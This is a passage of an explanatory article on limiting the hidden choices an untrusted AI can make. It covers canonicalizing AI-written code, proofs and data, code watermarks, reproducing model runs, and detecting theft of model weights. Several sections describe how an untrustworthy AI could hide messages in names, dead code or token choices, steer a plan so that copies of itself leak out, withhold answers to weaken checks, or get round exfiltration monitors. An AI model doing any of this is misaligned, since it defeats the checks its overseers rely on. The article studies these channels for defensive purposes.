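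Producers can instead normalise during the build. Debian does this with strip-nondeterminism, a program that, as Lamb explains, removes timestamps and other variable details that packaging introduces. Users then install the normalised file, and rebuilders can compare it bit for bit. A bad rule in such a program could damage a package but couldn't hide anything in it, because whatever the rule deletes is also missing from the installed file.

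## Canonicalizing programs, proofs and other artifacts written by AI

Build normalisers remove differences that arise while source code is turned into a binary, but they don't change the source code itself. If an AI system writes that code, it has already made most of its choices before the build starts. In online discussions of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, researchers have proposed canonicalizing the AI's answers too. A trusted program would convert each answer to the unique representative of its equivalence class before anyone reads, runs or installs it.

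### How much the proposal can remove

How well canonicalization works depends on the task. Some tasks, such as finding the 1,000th prime number (7,919), have only one correct answer. If the AI must also prove that no other answer is correct, it has no choice about which answer to give.

Other tasks have many correct answers that differ only in something arbitrary, such as the order of a list. Sorting or another canonicalization is enough for these.

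Sometimes canonicalizing is too hard, as in the earlier example that compares the remainders of squares. The proposal for such cases is to keep the answer inside a sealed computer and let people ask a question about it only if they prove that the reply is the same for all equivalent answers. In the example, they could ask for the remainder of x² but not for x itself.

Most real tasks have many acceptable answers that are not equivalent. Two delivery plans can both meet every deadline and still send different drivers to different streets. Canonicalization maps these plans to different representatives, so the AI can still choose between them. How much freedom the AI has left depends on the number of equivalence classes of acceptable answers. The proposal is to prove an upper limit on that number and use the AI only if the total stays very low. One suggested limit is about two bits a day, or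 at most four acceptable classes. That adds up to 730 bits, or 91 bytes, in a year.

If the specification allows too many classes, the remaining idea is to make the AI's choice close to random. A trusted source would supply the random numbers, and a calculation would bound how far the AI's choices depart from a neutral pattern. For example, if a neutral procedure would pick each of 16 plans equally often and the AI always picks the same one, the departure is four bits. This part of the proposal is only a sketch, and reducing the departure towards zero takes more and more computation. One participant in the discussion guessed that about a bit per sentence might still get through, or 1,000 bits in a text of 1,000 sentences.

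### A form that changes at random

Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, takes a different approach to choosing among classes. Fischer imagines the Oracle, a powerful but untrustworthy system that may pick its answers to serve a hidden purpose. An answer must be highly optimised to serve such a purpose well, so Fischer assumes that dangerous answers are rare among the acceptable ones.

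The recipient therefore adds a random condition. A randomly chosen hash function gives every answer a number from 0 to m − 1, and the recipient accepts only answers numbered 0. Suppose there are 10¹⁸ acceptable answers, a million of them dangerous, and m is 10¹⁵. About 1,000 acceptable answers meet the condition, and the chance that any dangerous one does is at most one in a billion. The Oracle still has about ten bits of choice, but only among these randomly selected answers. If m is about as large as the number of acceptable answers, roughly one answer is left, and the recipient has in effect drawn it at random.

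In the comments, a reader asked how anyone could rule out backdoors in AI-written code that work only when one particular valid implementation is combined with a subtle compiler bug and a hardware timing flaw. Fischer replied that such backdoors should be very rare among valid implementations, which is the situation the method is meant for. The reader then asked what the condition would look like in practice. One part of a compiler might have to declare each variable as late as possible and use only three registers (the processor's own storage slots), while another might have to declare every variable at the top and use all the registers. Fischer asked whether the reader meant requiring a canonical form "to remove degrees of freedom" from the AI. The reader answered that the canonical form should change at random.

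An AI that knows the canonical form in advance can search for a program whose canonical version triggers a compiler bug. This search is much less useful if the recipient picks the form after the AI has written the program.

Fischer's condition also works better on canonical forms than on raw text. If an AI can write a dangerous program in 10¹⁷ ways, for example by renaming its variables, then in the case above at least one version would very probably pass. Canonicalizing first reduces these versions to one, so the program has only one chance to pass.

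Another commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* objected that a single bit might be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose the Oracle's plan for curing cancer needs a database, and two products would work equally well, but users of one are known for leaving it open to the internet. The Oracle always picks that one, and outsiders copy the Oracle itself from the exposed backups. A third commenter replied that making this choice takes more than one bit in Fischer's scheme. If the random condition leaves two answers, the Oracle can choose between them, but they probably don't differ in which database they use. Fischer agreed. Canonicalization alone doesn't prevent the Oracle from choosing the database, because plans with different databases belong to different classes and both survive.

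The Oracle can also decide whether to answer, which lets it convey up to one bit per question. Fischer considers this especially dangerous if people respond to silence by lowering m, because the Oracle could wait until the condition is weak enough for a dangerous answer to pass.

### Graphs and other combinatorial objects

Graphs suit the proposal well because canonical labelling removes all freedom in how the vertices are numbered. Suppose a user asks an AI for a network of eight interchangeable computers, each cabled to exactly three others, in which every computer can reach every other. If the computers are numbered, there are 19,320 such networks, or 14.2 bits of freedom. Ignoring the numbering, there are only five, so canonical labelling leaves 2.3 bits.

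A stricter specification can remove those as well. If the user wants ten vertices with three neighbours each and no ring of fewer than five vertices, the only solution is the Petersen graph. Choosing among its 30,240 labelled versions can encode 14.9 bits, and canonical labelling turns them all into one. The user could also ask for the first solution in some fixed order, but then someone has to prove that no earlier one exists, which is often much harder than finding a solution.

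Programs can convert many other combinatorial objects to graphs. Suppose seven people must meet in groups of three so that every pair meets exactly once. A program can make a vertex for each person and each group, colour the two kinds differently, and join each person to their groups. All solutions give the same graph apart from the numbering of the vertices, so canonical labelling leaves the AI no choice. However, this treats the people as interchangeable. If they are named individuals, the 30 possible solutions have different groups, and the AI still has 4.9 bits of choice.

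### Formulas and data

If a question determines a formula up to equivalence, putting the answer in canonical form leaves the AI no choice over how it is written. Asked for a polynomial that gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, an AI might write n(n + 1)/2, (n² + n)/2 or something much longer. Multiplying out and sorting the terms always gives ½n² + ½n, because two polynomials that agree for every whole number n are the same polynomial. For other kinds of formulas, the recipient needs rewrite rules that terminate and are confluent, or must accept that the AI keeps some choice.

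For structured data, a fixed encoding such as JCS determines the order of the keys and how numbers are written. The recipient can also prescribe the fields and reject any others, but the AI still chooses the values. Suppose it marks 20 essays on a scale from 1 to 10, and for each essay a mark one point higher or lower would be equally defensible. There are then 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, acceptable sets of marks, which is 31.7 bits. Asking only for "pass" or "fail" would leave a choice just for the borderline essays. Adding a field for free-text remarks would give the AI far more choice than the marks do.

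### Formal proofs

The writer of a formal, computer-checked proof can choose among many lemmas, names and orders of steps, so a long proof can be written in very many ways. The recipient doesn't need to canonicalize the proof. Once Lean's kernel or another proof checker has accepted it, the recipient can delete it and pass on only the statement, marked as proved.

Lean's logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. Later theorems can use the statement, but they cannot depend on which proof established it. All valid proofs of a statement therefore form one class, which the word "proved" can represent.

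An AI might prove that there is a prime number above 1,000 by giving 1,009 or 1,013. Someone who sees only the checked statement can't tell which number the proof used. If the recipient needs an actual prime, the AI again chooses which one to give, unless the request is for the smallest, 1,009.

If the user wrote the statement, the AI controls only whether a proof arrives and how long it takes. If the AI writes the statement or its underlying definitions, it has many more choices, and the result may not be what the user wanted. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, discusses the mathematics that OpenAI's system produced in October 2026 and identifies incorrect translation into Lean as the main issue with Lean checks, ahead of bugs in Lean, because Lean then verifies a different theorem. For instance, if "prime" were defined so that no number qualified, Lean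 would accept a proof that every prime is even. The recipient should therefore read the statement and all its definitions. They should also check that the proof adds no axioms of its own, and run the check on an isolated machine, because a Lean file can run programs while Lean processes it.

People also read proofs to learn why a theorem is true and to reuse the method, and they can do neither if the proof is deleted. Gasarch reports that most or all of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts, but expects people to work through the proofs in time and produce enlightening versions. They can do that only if somebody keeps the originals.

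A recipient could ask a different AI system to explain the proof. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog with Gasarch, got Anthropic's Claude to produce a better-written version of OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in complexity theory. But because the explanation is free text, the second system can make choices of its own, and some of the first system's choices may carry over. The recipient could restrict both texts to a few readers and have everyone else use only the statement.

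### Why no program can canonicalize programs

Programs are the hardest artifacts to canonicalize. No algorithm can canonicalize them by behaviour, and the proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program P ever stops on a given input x.

Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

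Now suppose a program c could canonicalize programs. For any P and x, write two programs:

- A ignores its input, runs P on x while hiding anything P prints, and then prints 1.
- B runs forever and prints nothing.

If P never stops on x, A and B behave the same. If P does stop, A prints 1 and B doesn't. So c(A) = c(B) exactly when P never stops on x, and comparing c(A) with c(B) would solve the halting problem. Therefore c can't exist either.

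Whether two programs behave the same remains undecidable even if only programs that always stop are accepted. Given any program P and input x, let A take a number n, run P on x for n steps, and print 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. Let B print 0 for every n. Both always stop, and they behave the same exactly when P never stops on x.

A canonical form exists in principle. For example, it could be the shortest program with the given behaviour, or the alphabetically first of these if several tie. But the proof shows that no program can find it in every case, so real tools are only normalisers.

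### What a normaliser can do

The easiest step is to parse the program and print it again from its syntax tree, which Python's standard library can do. Unlike ordinary formatting, this removes comments and blank lines along with the rest of the layout. Python's documentation strings stay in the tree because a program can read them, so the normaliser has to delete them separately.

Systematic renaming replaces variable names with a fixed sequence, such as v1, v2 and v3 in order of first appearance. Hackage, the package archive for the Haskell language, documents a function that does this for single expressions and turns xx + yy into i + j. The normaliser must keep any name that other software uses, and must not pick a new name that already means something else in the program. Python code can also look up a variable by name at run time, and a cautious normaliser would reject code that does.

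Canonical renaming makes code harder to review. *Towards Tracing Code Provenance with Code Watermarking* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that bad names were behind the rejection of 21.7% of proposed changes in two large software projects, Eclipse and Mozilla. But an untrusted author can choose misleading names, such as `verified` for data that no step has verified. Reviewers could read the code with names and run the version without them, as long as a trusted program generates that version from the code they read.

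A normaliser can also delete dead code, meaning code that has no effect. It can easily recognise lines that follow a return statement, or calculations whose results the program never uses. No normaliser can find all dead code, because whether a line ever runs can depend on whether an earlier loop ever stops. Dead code that the normaliser misses can hold a message of any length.

Sorting independent functions by name doesn't fix their order if the AI chose the names. It is better to sort them by a hash of their contents. The hash is calculated after renaming, with each call to another function replaced by that function's hash. The programming language Unison identifies functions by hashes of this kind. Functions that call each other in a circle need special treatment, because each one's hash depends on another's.

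A program can be split into functions in different ways, and none is naturally canonical. *Canonicalization* (2018), an essay about compilers, considers two extreme rules. A compiler could replace every call with a copy of the called function's code, or it could move every repeated piece of code into its own function. Neither is very practical, so most compilers use rules of thumb.

The impossibility proof does not apply to a language too restricted to express arbitrary computation. Regular expressions, the patterns that many programs use to recognise things like postcodes, are one such language. Many patterns can describe the same set of strings, but the smallest deterministic finite automaton for that set, a machine that reads a string letter by letter and has finitely many states, is unique apart from the numbering of its states. A program can compute this machine from any of the patterns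 and number its states in the order it first reaches them. The machine may be much larger than the pattern. For strings of a's and b's whose tenth letter from the end is a, the pattern is short and the machine needs 1,024 states.

The strictest restriction is to let the AI only fill in settings for a program that people wrote. If there are five yes-or-no settings, its choices can carry at most five bits of information.

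All these steps need sound rules, as comparing builds does. An unsound rule is worse here because the recipient runs the rewritten program instead of only comparing it.

### A short function, counted

Suppose a user asks an AI for a Python function that averages the prices up to a limit, and specifies the names `average`, `prices` and `limit`. The prices are a list of whole numbers of cents. The AI might write this:

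```python
def average(prices, limit):
    # mean of the prices up to the limit
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price <= limit:
            total = total + price
            count = count + 1
    return total / count
```

The table counts some of the ways to rewrite the function without changing what it does. It assumes 16 plausible wordings for the comment and four plausible names for each of the three inner variables.

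| Choice | Options | Bits | Step that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the comment | 16 | 4 | Reprinting from the syntax tree |
| A blank line or none in each of 8 gaps | 2⁸ = 256 | 8 | Reprinting from the syntax tree |
| Names of `total`, `count` and `price` | 4³ = 64 | 6 | Systematic renaming |
| Order of the two starting lines | 2 | 1 | Ordering independent lines |
| Order of the two updates | 2 | 1 | Ordering independent lines |
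| `price <= limit` or `limit >= price` | 2 | 1 | Rewrite rule |
| Each update as `x = x + y`, `x = y + x` or `x += y` | 3² = 9 | 3.2 | Rewrite rule |

Together these give about 18.9 million versions, or 24.2 bits, and the steps in the last column reduce them to one.

Renaming variables and ordering lines depend on each other. Once the variable names are removed, `total = 0` and `count = 0` are identical, so the normaliser can't sort them by their text. It has to compare how the program uses each variable later, such as adding a price to one and 1 to the other. In general this is a graph-labelling problem, with variables and operations as vertices.

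Several choices remain, including which algorithm to use. The AI could have collected the matching prices in a list and divided its sum by its length, gone through the prices twice, or sorted them and stopped at the first one above the limit. These three algorithms and the original loop give the same results if the prices are whole numbers, but no simple rule turns one into another. With fractional prices, Python's built-in `sum` can differ from the loop in the last digits, because it has corrected for rounding errors since version 3.12.

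The request also doesn't say what the function should do if no price is within the limit. The function above stops with an error, but it could return 0 or nothing. These behaviours differ, so canonicalization should not merge them. Four algorithms and three behaviours make 12 possible functions, or 3.6 bits of choice. In a project with 100 such functions, normalising would cut the AI's freedom from at least 2,400 bits to about 360. If the user also specified what to do when no price is within the limit, 200 bits would be left.

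### Watermarks as a measurement

Research on watermarking gives a lower limit on the freedom in real AI-written code. A code watermark is a hidden mark that identifies the system that wrote the code. It consists of choices among equivalent ways of writing the code, so the author must have at least as many bits of freedom as the watermark can hold.

Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, watermark code using choices much like those in the table. Each variable name carries two bits through its style (`num_val`, `numVal`, `NumVal` or `NUM_VAL`), and each place where the code could use either form from one of eight equivalent pairs carries one bit. They counted the available bits in Python solutions to 250 programming problems. Files by GPT-4.1 averaged 109 lines and 92.1 bits, and files by Llama 4 averaged 59 lines and 51.7 bits, a little under one bit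 per line in both cases. The total freedom in writing the code is much larger, since the count leaves out the words in the names, the content of the comments and the choice of algorithm.

Earlier work by Li and colleagues hid marks only in the choice of variable names and fitted in less information, 0.0826 bits per token (a word or symbol), or about 8 bits in an average Java function of 99 tokens.

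Ordinary transformations remove little of a mark unless they change the feature that carries it. Formatting removes none of the bits that Choi and colleagues use, because it doesn't change the syntax tree. Li and colleagues could read 87% of their bits correctly in unchanged code, and restructuring loops and conditions made no difference. Renaming a quarter of the variables lowered this to 78%, and renaming all of them lowered it to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

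Newer marks survive renaming. *MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the same short mark into both the names and the structure of the code, so that either is enough to detect it. It still detected 96–99% of marked programs after renaming, 92–98% after an automatic tool had restructured the code, and 97–100% after the formatter Black. *SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) ties the mark to learned features of the code's meaning, and read 82–84% of the bits correctly after every identifier was renamed. A normaliser that only reformats and renames would therefore leave a well-designed hidden message largely readable.

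Having another AI rewrite the code is more effective. Choi and colleagues gave marked files to five models and asked them to refactor the code without changing its behaviour. Their 24-bit identifier survived in at most 1.6% of files with the four stronger models and in 32.8% with the older GPT-3.5-turbo, which often left some names unchanged. They also prove that no such mark can survive a rewriter whose output depends only on what the program does. Marked and unmarked versions behave the same, so this rewriter would produce the same output for both, and a reader could only guess the identifier, with a one in 16.8 million chance of being right.

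The output of that ideal rewriter would depend only on the code's behaviour, and the halting problem rules out any program that achieves this for all inputs and always preserves the behaviour. Real rewriters read the text and can carry over some of its features. Nie and colleagues still detected their mark in 51–54% of programs after GPT-4o had rewritten them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RoCoMark*, trained a watermark to survive rewriting. An AI rewriter repeatedly looked for better ways to destroy the mark, and the marking program adapted to them. In tests with five rewriting models, including GPT-5.5, they read 75.3% of the hidden bits correctly on average. If the errors are independent, each hidden bit still carries about 0.19 bits of information. Choi and colleagues' near-zero survival rates are compatible with this result because they count only complete identifiers, from a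 scheme that had not adapted to rewriters. A recipient therefore can't assume that one pass through another model removes a message, especially if the author knows how rewriters behave.

### Normalising also removes marks of origin

A watermark can help a company trace a security flaw to the model that wrote the code, help a court decide who copied what, or help a teacher identify work done with a forbidden tool. A recipient who normalises the code may destroy this evidence, and watermark designers treat such a recipient as an attacker. Nie and colleagues assume that attackers don't know the exact watermarking rules, because anyone who did could rewrite all the affected code and remove the mark.

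A trusted marking program can reduce the conflict. Choi and colleagues' program first normalises the names and the eight pairs of forms, then sets each of them according to the identifier and a secret key. If the provider runs it on code that an AI has written, the identifier replaces whatever the AI had expressed through those choices. The program would have to normalise much more to stop the AI from using other features, such as the words in the names.

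A recipient who normalises the code again still erases the provider's mark. The recipient can have the mark checked before normalising and keep a signed record of the result, or store the original file for later checks. The original still contains all the AI's choices, so it should be kept where no one will run it and no other AI system can read it.

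## Reproducing the run of the model that wrote the artifact

Normalising an AI system's output limits what reaches the recipient, regardless of how the output was produced. The recipient can also check how it was produced by repeating the model's run and comparing the results. A run resembles a build. Its inputs are the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the prompt, the software, the hardware and a random seed, and its output is text. In *Preferred form of modification*, a reader's comment on LWN during Debian's debate on AI-written contributions, excors (2026) saw no difference between reproducing a run and reproducing other builds, which also needs largely the same compiler, options and type of processor. By default, though, two runs with the same prompt and seed often produce different texts.

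### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model turns the scores into probabilities. If the text so far is "Feynman was born in", the probabilities might be 70% for "Queens", 25% for "New" and 5% for "Brooklyn". The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, adds up the probabilities in order, and picks the first token that brings the total above that number. A draw of 0.50 gives "Queens", 0.80 gives "New" and 0.97 gives "Brooklyn". The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position.

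Some software instead adds a random amount to each score and takes the highest total, which leaves each token's chance of being chosen unchanged. Either way, the seed determines all the random numbers, so the same seed and the same scores give the same text. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score and needs no seed.

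### Why repeated runs differ

The scores themselves can change from run to run because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Computers do this arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so they round after every addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

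Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different sums.

A model's scores come from very long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits among its cores. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the GPU splits the sums. The same prompt sent twice may run with three other requests the first time and thirty the second. The GPU then groups the additions differently, and the scores change slightly.

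A language model server returns exactly the same answers when it gets exactly the same set of requests, but users don't control what other people send to it. Many programmers, including excors, blame varying answers on the unpredictable order in which parallel threads finish. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the main cause, because the usual software for running language models rarely adds numbers in an order that depends on thread timing.

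*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured how batch size affects models that turn text into lists of numbers. Changing the batch size moved the results by only about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU, while repeated runs were identical. Software whose results did not depend on batch size on one type of processor still gave different numbers on another type.

A tiny change matters when the choice of token is nearly a tie. With a draw of 0.70, lowering the probability of "Queens" from 0.7000001 to 0.6999999 changes the next token to "New", and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with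 "New York City".

Outputs vary less when the experimenter controls the server. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) sent one prompt with one seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. The answers split into different continuations at about 5% of the points in the text. When the researchers ran a smaller model on their own system, the share was 0.2%.

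### Computation that ignores the batch

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that they group the additions the same way whatever the batch size. For example, one step of the model adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens. The usual software might split a sum over 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 to keep its cores busy, and use a different number of parts when the load changes. The new routine always uses pieces of 256 tokens, so the last piece here has 232. With the new routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

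This approach is slower. On one GPU with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the adoption of the same approach in SGLang, a program for running models. Hatta's *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts SGLang's overhead at about 34%. It also describes LLM-42, a project that checks tokens after generating them and redoes those that fail, so that the overhead falls mainly on the requests that need repeatable output.

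Even with the new routines, a different type of GPU or a new software version can change the result, so the verifier needs the same GPU type and software version as the provider.

### Recomputing every bit from a record

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, leaves the computation unchanged and asks the provider to record what it depends on:

- the type of GPU;
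- the exact weights, in the number format used;
- how the provider divided the work among several GPUs;
- the versions of all the software;
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one integer per step. If the server processes prompts and generates answers in the same batch, it must also record each request's stage and length.

When Cankaya matched these conditions, repeated runs gave identical bits, even on different cards of the same type. The exception was a routine for some compressed models that adds numbers in the order they arrive. Switching to another routine for the same model removed the variation.

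The verifier doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA GPU. In one test on part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. It doesn't yet cover other manufacturers' chips or the mixture-of-experts design of most leading models, which uses only some of the weights for each token.

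An exact comparison has no tolerance to set, so an honest provider with correct records passes. If a dishonest provider falsifies a share p of the records and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this is 96%, however many records there are in total. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 conversations a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times that computing power once the work of imitating the GPU is included.

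Rounding errors can help expose a provider who secretly adds requests to a batch. The extra requests change the batch size, which often changes the rounding and makes the check fail. Batch-independent routines would hide the extra requests, so Cankaya suggests that an inspector might require routines whose results depend on whatever the inspector wants to monitor. This doesn't always work, because in Cankaya's tests the batch size stopped affecting how the model read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

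### Tests that tolerate small differences

The verifier often has different hardware from the provider, or no record of batch sizes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this situation, in which the provider and the verifier share the seed. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass, which gives the scores for every position and is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer. For each position, the verifier works out which token the seed should have selected.

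More than 98% of the provider's tokens match the expected ones. When a token differs, the verifier measures how far its score fell below that of the expected token. Rounding can explain only a small gap. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues set the test to raise false alarms on 1% of honest batches. It reliably detected a wrong seed, or weights compressed to 4-bit numbers, within 100 to 500 tokens, and a subtler compression of the model's working memory within 1,000 to 5,000. For a mixture-of-experts model, it couldn't reliably detect that a provider had set the temperature to 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from several types of GPU, but it could when both sides used the same type.

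For this test, the provider only has to use an agreed seed. But the verifier needs the weights and the provider's exact sampling method, so outsiders can't test models whose weights are secret. Customers of open models can already use the test at temperature 0, where no seed is needed. A dishonest provider could evade it by running the correct model only for requests at temperature 0.

A variant compares compressed summaries of the model's internal values and can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. It shows only that the values match the text, so a provider could pass by writing any text, running the real model over it and sending the resulting values. The seed test detects this because it also checks how the provider chose each token.

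Cryptographic proofs would let the verifier avoid repeating the computation, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about half an hour for each pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and ordinary generation needs one pass per token.

### Detecting theft of model weights

A company that serves a model with secret weights has to send out large amounts of text, and an attacker who controls the server could hide the weights in that text by choosing among plausible tokens. Rinberg and colleagues propose that a separate, trusted server recompute a random sample of the answers with their recorded seeds.

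Under a fixed seed, rounding leaves only one possible token at most positions. At the rest, the verifier has to accept two or more, and an attacker who wants to pass the check can only choose among these tokens. As a rough approximation, Rinberg and colleagues assume that 2% of positions allow two tokens and the others only one, so a 500-token answer can carry about ten bits. Without any check, a free choice from a typical vocabulary carries about 16 bits per token, or 8,000 bits in the answer.

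The paper's test scores each token by how well rounding could explain it. On Qwen3-30B, an open model, the test reduced the information that could leak to less than 0.5% of what could leak without it. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1% in its abstract and as 0.01% in its introduction. Stealing one terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. This bound assumes that the verifying server is honest, the logs are complete, the attacker can't predict which answers the server will check, and information can't leak another way, such as through the timing of replies.

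Rinberg and colleagues leave open when to raise the alarm. A rule that reacts to the first suspicious token will eventually flag honest traffic, while a patient attacker may leave little evidence in any one answer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) presents a test that accumulates evidence over many answers and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long it runs.

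The test works like a bet that the server is cheating, at odds that are fair if the server is honest. A gambler who starts a fair game with one coin has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding 200 coins. Suppose that 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch at a position where the expected token led by a wide margin. At the highest stake the test allows, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the gambler's money by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. If an attack raises the share of such answers to half, the money grows 2.75-fold with every two answers and passes 200 coins after about eleven answers.

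Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues place seven such bets, each with a different margin, and raise the alarm when their average reaches 200, which gives a false-alarm chance of at most 0.5%. The other 0.5% covers the risk that they underestimated the mismatch rates of honest traffic. They simulated streams of 250 answers from four models, with two kinds of attacker. The first can't see the seed, while the second uses it to change tokens only at near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur. The last two columns show the highest rate they tested for the second kind.

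| Model | Honest answers with a mismatch | Seed hidden: median answers before alarm | Seed known: bits hidden per token | Seed known: streams that raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

No honest stream triggered the alarm. For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token labelled dangerous under Rinberg and colleagues' scheme. That rule flagged nearly every honest stream and missed every attack by the attacker who couldn't see the seed. Rinberg and colleagues didn't prescribe an alarm rule, so this tests only one way of using their labels.

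The guarantee also depends on calibration. The operator has to measure honest mismatch rates while the server is known to be clean, and repeat the measurement if the software or the mix of prompts changes.

At 0.030 bits per token, a 500-token answer carries 15 bits, so about 17 answers could carry a 256-bit encryption key without raising the alarm. Stealing one terabyte of weights at this rate would take about 260 trillion tokens, or roughly 130 days of all the traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, at the two trillion tokens a day that Cankaya cites.

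### What a match proves, and who should set the seed

If rerunning the model reproduces a text, the match links the text to the declared model, prompt and seed, just as a matching rebuild links a binary to its source. It shows someone who receives AI-written code that the declared model wrote the code and that nobody altered it afterwards.

Reproducing the run doesn't restrict what the model tends to write. If training has taught a model to hide messages in variable names, an honest rerun will produce the same names and the texts will match, just as rebuilders who share a compromised compiler get the same compromised binary. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case because their scheme protects against a malicious server, not against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour.

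A provider that picks the seed can also choose among the outputs. It can try seeds until an answer carries a hidden message, just as a signer can keep signing until a signature carries one. That answer passes every check described here, because the declared seed does produce it. The verifier should therefore set the seed after the prompt is final and allow only one run. If the provider can still change the prompt once it knows the seed, it can try different wordings instead.

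Rinberg and colleagues recommend that a trusted system compute the random numbers by hashing the seed with a secret key, and that it limit and log repeated attempts. Including the text written so far in the hash makes it harder for the server to plan ahead. In the strictest version, the trusted system releases the random numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous token.

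Who should set the seed depends on the threat. Karvonen and colleagues want providers to let customers choose seeds, because in their setting the customer does the checking. Rinberg and colleagues advise against it, because a customer could be the thief's accomplice.

Choosing a seed carefully has little effect on the output if the model gives one output a very high probability. A model that gives a variable name a probability of 99.9% will write that name under almost every seed. At temperature 0 there is no seed to manipulate, but the output then consists entirely of the model's most probable token at each step.

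### Reproducible builds for the models themselves

These checks take the weights as given. Checking whether the weights came from the declared training would require repeating the training. Hatta argues that AI systems need their own reproducible builds for this purpose.

Hatta starts from copyleft, the licensing rule that anyone who distributes a program must also provide its source code. Copyleft is useful because the source determines the binary, so people who study or change the source know what they will be running. No single ingredient determines a model in this way, because the weights depend on the training code, data, settings, random numbers, software and hardware. Nobody can find tampering by reading billions of weights, so Hatta concludes that the only possible audit is to check that the declared inputs produce the declared weights.

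Hatta is mainly concerned with future systems that can improve or copy themselves, and sets out seven requirements:

1. The developer lists every input, including the exact training data.
2. Training is deterministic, or the developer states how much variation is acceptable and how to test for it.
3. The developer specifies the hardware and software, or supplies replacements for routines that vary.
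4. Independent organisations repeat the training, or at least the model's runs, and publish hashes.
5. A signed log records every change the system makes to itself.
6. Those changes keep the system reproducible.
7. The rules are affordable.

Hatta describes the sixth as an open research problem that no existing design is known to solve.

Some evidence suggests that deterministic training is feasible. Hatta reports that Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial one. Cankaya notes that training uses more routines that add numbers in order of arrival, but that leading developers already prefer deterministic alternatives.

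Cost is a serious objection, because repeating the training of a leading model means paying for all of it again, while a volunteer can rebuild a Linux package on their own server. Hatta concedes that this isn't a reasonable demand for models with a trillion weights and proposes starting with small specialised models, or repeating only samples of the training. A sample can expose a false record of the steps it covers but gives much weaker assurance about the rest.

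Training data is a harder problem because much of it contains personal information or copyrighted text that developers can't legally pass on, and many developers don't disclose what they used. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI therefore asks only for enough information to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Hatta points out that equivalent data won't produce identical weights, so nobody could check the original weights this way. Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy also consider the definition too weak, and some Debian developers think that most models it accepts would fail Debian's rules. Training inside protected hardware, as in attested builds, could in principle certify that the weights came from a particular secret dataset, but outsiders still couldn't examine the data for deliberately planted examples.

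Hatta also considers the objection that such rules would favour large companies, which can most easily afford to comply. Hatta proposes scaling the obligations to the size and use of the model and having a shared, neutral body do the checking. This would help small developers only if somebody pays for that body, and Hatta doesn't say who would.
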